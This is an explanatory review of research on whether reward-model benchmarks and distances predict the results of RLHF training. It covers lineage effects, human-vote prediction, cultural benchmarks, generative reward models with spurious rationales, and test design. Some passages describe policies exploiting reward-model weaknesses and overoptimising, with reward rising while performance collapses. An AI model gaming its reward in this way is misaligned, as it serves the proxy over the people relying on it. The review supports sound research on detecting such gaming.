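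Their experiment also comes closest to a direct test of a distance against accuracy. They scored five responses to each prompt with the proxy and the gold model, computed the Pearson correlation for each prompt, and averaged the results. Converting this average to a distance gives the version with a separate scale for each prompt. The conversion only reverses the order, so the distance would have the same rank correlations with the opposite sign.

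| Measure | Rank correlation, best-of-n | Rank correlation, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation within prompts, five responses | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Accuracy on all pairs of the five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Calibration error, five responses | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The Pearson correlation scores only 0.007 and 0.014 higher than accuracy on the same responses. Drawing new test responses changed each figure by about as much, so the difference may be due to chance. Using five responses instead of two mattered more than the choice between correlation and accuracy.

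This set-up had little chance of showing a difference between the two measures. All ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in the amount of label noise. If two models' scores are jointly normal, each level of pairwise agreement corresponds to exactly one correlation (80 percent agreement to 0.81, for example), so both measures would rank the reward models the same way. A distance can do better than accuracy only where some reward models put responses in the right order but get the sizes of the gaps between them wrong. The study did not include a test of the distance with one common scale, which is the version suited to KL-penalised training.

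### Best-of-n and the lineage effect

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-16 results for 113 reward models. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. Average results over seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions, had a correlation of 0.87 with average RewardBench 2 scores. They deliberately chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave too many correct responses for the choice of reward model to matter much. The correlation would probably be lower with a strong language model.

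They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO and β = 0.05. Most of these reward models also started from a Tulu model, but three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same base model. Two others started from Tulu but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. Three more were controls trained on deliberately reversed preferences. In the table, the best-of-16 column averages seven tasks and the PPO column averages nine, so the two aren't comparable. The starting policy scores 54.1 on the nine tasks.

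| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three reward models with a Llama Instruct base have the highest benchmark scores and the best results with best-of-16, but PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. PPO with the nine reward models in the first row improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and among those nine the benchmark score made almost no difference. The one that scored 49.8 led to a result of 60.2, and the one that scored 68.5 led to 59.8.

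The published scores also show how much a correlation can depend on a few bad models. Across all 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 and the PPO result have a correlation of 0.72, but without the three controls it is −0.72. For best-of-16, the correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.65 but stays positive. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RewardBench, PPE and another benchmark, so the problem isn't specific to RewardBench 2. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model of the policy's own lineage, rather than using the high-scoring model itself.

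The evidence for a lineage effect comes from PPO runs that used three reward models and started from one policy, Tulu. These runs can't show whether the mismatch caused the poor results or whether reward models with a Llama Instruct base are bad for PPO in general. Training a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model would separate the two explanations. The gap persisted with a weaker KL penalty. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint of each run over a range of settings, which hides any decline later in training.

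A distance computed on the starting policy's responses would probably not have revealed the effect either. The reward models with a Llama Instruct base did best in best-of-16, which selected from that policy's responses. The problem under PPO presumably involves responses that became common only during training, or how the scores guided the policy towards them. Measuring the distance again on responses from later checkpoints would test the first possibility.

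### Predicting human votes

Frick and colleagues used people's votes as the outcome instead of a gold model or a set of tasks. They chose nine high-scoring reward models and used each to build training data for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The language model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response the reward model scored highest was the chosen response, and a response at a randomly drawn rank was the rejected one. They trained a policy on each dataset with DPO and entered the policies in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

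The nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained language model they started from. Four policies ended slightly below that model, although the differences were within the margin of error. On the usual scale for such ratings, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means users would prefer the best one in about 56 percent of votes.

Accuracy on PPE's human preferences predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, possibly because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. A reward model's ability to reproduce the ranking of 20 language models barely predicted the ratings. RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the ratings, but the researchers had picked the nine models from among its high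 scorers, which leaves little variation in the scores to correlate with the ratings.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also chose this correlation after seeing the results, as the best from a large set of combinations of metric and prompt category, 49 for the human votes alone. The benchmark's votes and the votes on the trained policies come from the same website, and most of the training prompts come from the same pool as the benchmark's. These similarities probably make PPE a better predictor here than it would be for a developer with different users.

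The experiment also couldn't have shown any benefit from measuring the sizes of score differences. Two reward models that rank the 16 responses in the same order produce identical training data, even if the gaps between their scores differ. Reinforcement learning on the scores themselves would be a better test of a distance.

The results suggest a limit to the lineage effect. The reward model InternLM2-7B, which comes from a different family than the policy, raised the rating to 1204, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which shares the policy's family, left it at 1176. Here each reward model only ranked responses that the starting policy had already written, as in best-of-n, so the effect may occur only when the policy generates new responses as it trains.

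### When the benchmark matches the task

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, compared two multilingual benchmarks. M-RewardBench is a translation of RewardBench. Their own benchmark, CARB, tests knowledge of ten cultures, along with their values, safety norms and idioms. Each of its 8,576 items has one appropriate response and three wrong ones, which the researchers produced by giving language models reference material that didn't match the culture in question.

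In one comparison of M-RewardBench and CARB, researchers trained Tulu 3 8B SFT using GRPO with each of 17 reward models, then tested the resulting policies on three sets of cultural questions. M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the results (r² below 0.1), and the relationship was not statistically significant. CARB scores explained more than 60 percent, equivalent to a correlation of at least 0.77. CARB was also a much better predictor of results from best-of-16 sampling, which was tested with 20 reward models.

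A benchmark on culture should predict performance on cultural tasks better than a translated general benchmark does. CARB also shares some methods with the tests, since GPT-4o helped write its prompts and graded the policies on two of the three tests. The strong fit is still surprising given the results of Malik and colleagues, because the 17 reward models had various base models while the policy was the same. A few very poor reward models could produce a fit like this, as they did in the RewardBench 2 runs. The lineage effect might also be weaker with GRPO or on cultural questions.

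Wen and colleagues found a similar but less consistent benefit from matching the prompts. For best-of-n, accuracy on coding prompts had a rank correlation of 0.72 with results on coding, and the corresponding figure for maths was 0.61. For PPO, the maths figure was only 0.15. They suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during training.

### Reward models that write a rationale

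Some recent reward models compare two responses in writing before naming the better one. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two of these generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, in *R-Align*. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 (88.5 and 87.9 percent on pairs) and PPE's human preferences (65.1 and 65.2 percent). Lai and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

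Lai and colleagues define spurious correctness as the share of a reward model's correct verdicts in which the stated rationale misses the real reason for the preference. For instance, the rationale might cite bullet points when the response is better because it is kinder. On the three benchmarks, this share was 37 to 62 percent for RRM-32B and 20 to 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Training a reward model to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts reduced the share, and they report that it also led to better policies.

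Comparing two reward models is enough to show that equal accuracy can lead to opposite results, but not that spurious correctness is the cause. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and judged whether other rationales matched them. It also has the lowest rate of spurious correctness in the comparison, so the measure may partly reflect similarity to Gemini.

Reward models that return a verdict instead of a score have no offset or scale, so their outputs can't be centred. A developer could sample many verdicts on each pair of responses and use the Bradley-Terry model to convert the share of wins into a score difference. But computing a distance from these differences would still not check the reasons for the verdicts. For example, the distance could reveal a reliance on bullet points only if the sample contained pairs in which the worse response had them.

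### What each kind of measure offers

A benchmark's main advantage is that its labels are more reliable than a gold reward model's scores. Malik and colleagues checked every maths item by hand and used programs to verify the items on following precise instructions. The distance between two reward models does not show which is better. Benchmarks also deliberately include difficult cases, such as subtle factual errors and dangerous requests, which a sample of ordinary prompts may miss. Because everyone uses the same items, developers can compare reward models without access to each other's data.

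A distance between reward models reflects the sizes of score differences, and a developer can compute it on their own prompts and the current policy's responses. The difference between CARB and M-RewardBench shows how much the choice of prompts can matter.

A benchmark score is a poor substitute for comparing two reward models directly, which needs no labels. Two models that each get 80 percent of pairs right may agree on every pair, or they may make entirely different errors and agree on only 60 percent. With two responses per prompt and rewards scaled separately for each prompt, the distance between them could be anywhere from 0 to 0.63. A developer who wants to replace a reward model without changing the policy's behaviour needs to know that distance. A high score doesn't rule out serious disagreement either. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest average in the RewardBench 2 results,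 84.1, yet when Luo and colleagues searched for disagreements, the judge usually rejected its choice.

### How to test a distance fairly

A fair test would compute the distance and the benchmark score for the same reward models and compare both with the results of the same training runs. The reward models should differ in base model, training data and method, and some should have similar accuracy but different score gaps. Otherwise the two measures will rank the reward models alike, as they nearly did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Nine or ten reward models are too few. With 30, a correlation of 0.77 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.89.

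An experiment should train several policies against each reward model, with different random seeds and an algorithm that responds to the scores themselves. It should measure the true reward at a KL divergence or number of steps fixed in advance, because picking the best checkpoint hides overoptimisation. If the KL penalty coefficient β is the same for every reward model, the distance shouldn't ignore the scale of the rewards.

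A distance from a gold model on the developer's own prompts might predict better than RewardBench 2 only because the prompts match. The test should therefore also compute accuracy on the same prompts and responses, with the gold model's preferences as labels. Comparing this accuracy with the distance tests the distance formula, and comparing this accuracy with the public benchmark score tests the value of the developer's own data. If people judge the final policies, both measures should use human ratings of the same responses instead of the gold model.

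Defining a distance between reward models involves many choices, including the source and number of responses and whether to use a common scale. Researchers should make these choices using one group of reward models, then predict the results for a second group before training any policies on that group, much as Wang and colleagues fixed their forecasts of reward-model edits in advance. Reward models with the same base model should all be in the same group, since they tend to make similar errors. Researchers should also compare the prediction with simple alternatives, such as predicting from whether the reward model and policy share a lineage, or from how much the scores vary among the policy's own responses.

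The margin of error should be computed by resampling whole reward models rather than pairs. Wen and colleagues had 90 pairs but only ten reward models, so treating the pairs as independent would make the result look too certain. A high correlation across all the models is not enough, because a few very bad models can produce it. A more useful test would select one model from each held-out group by distance and one by benchmark score, then compare the policies trained with them.
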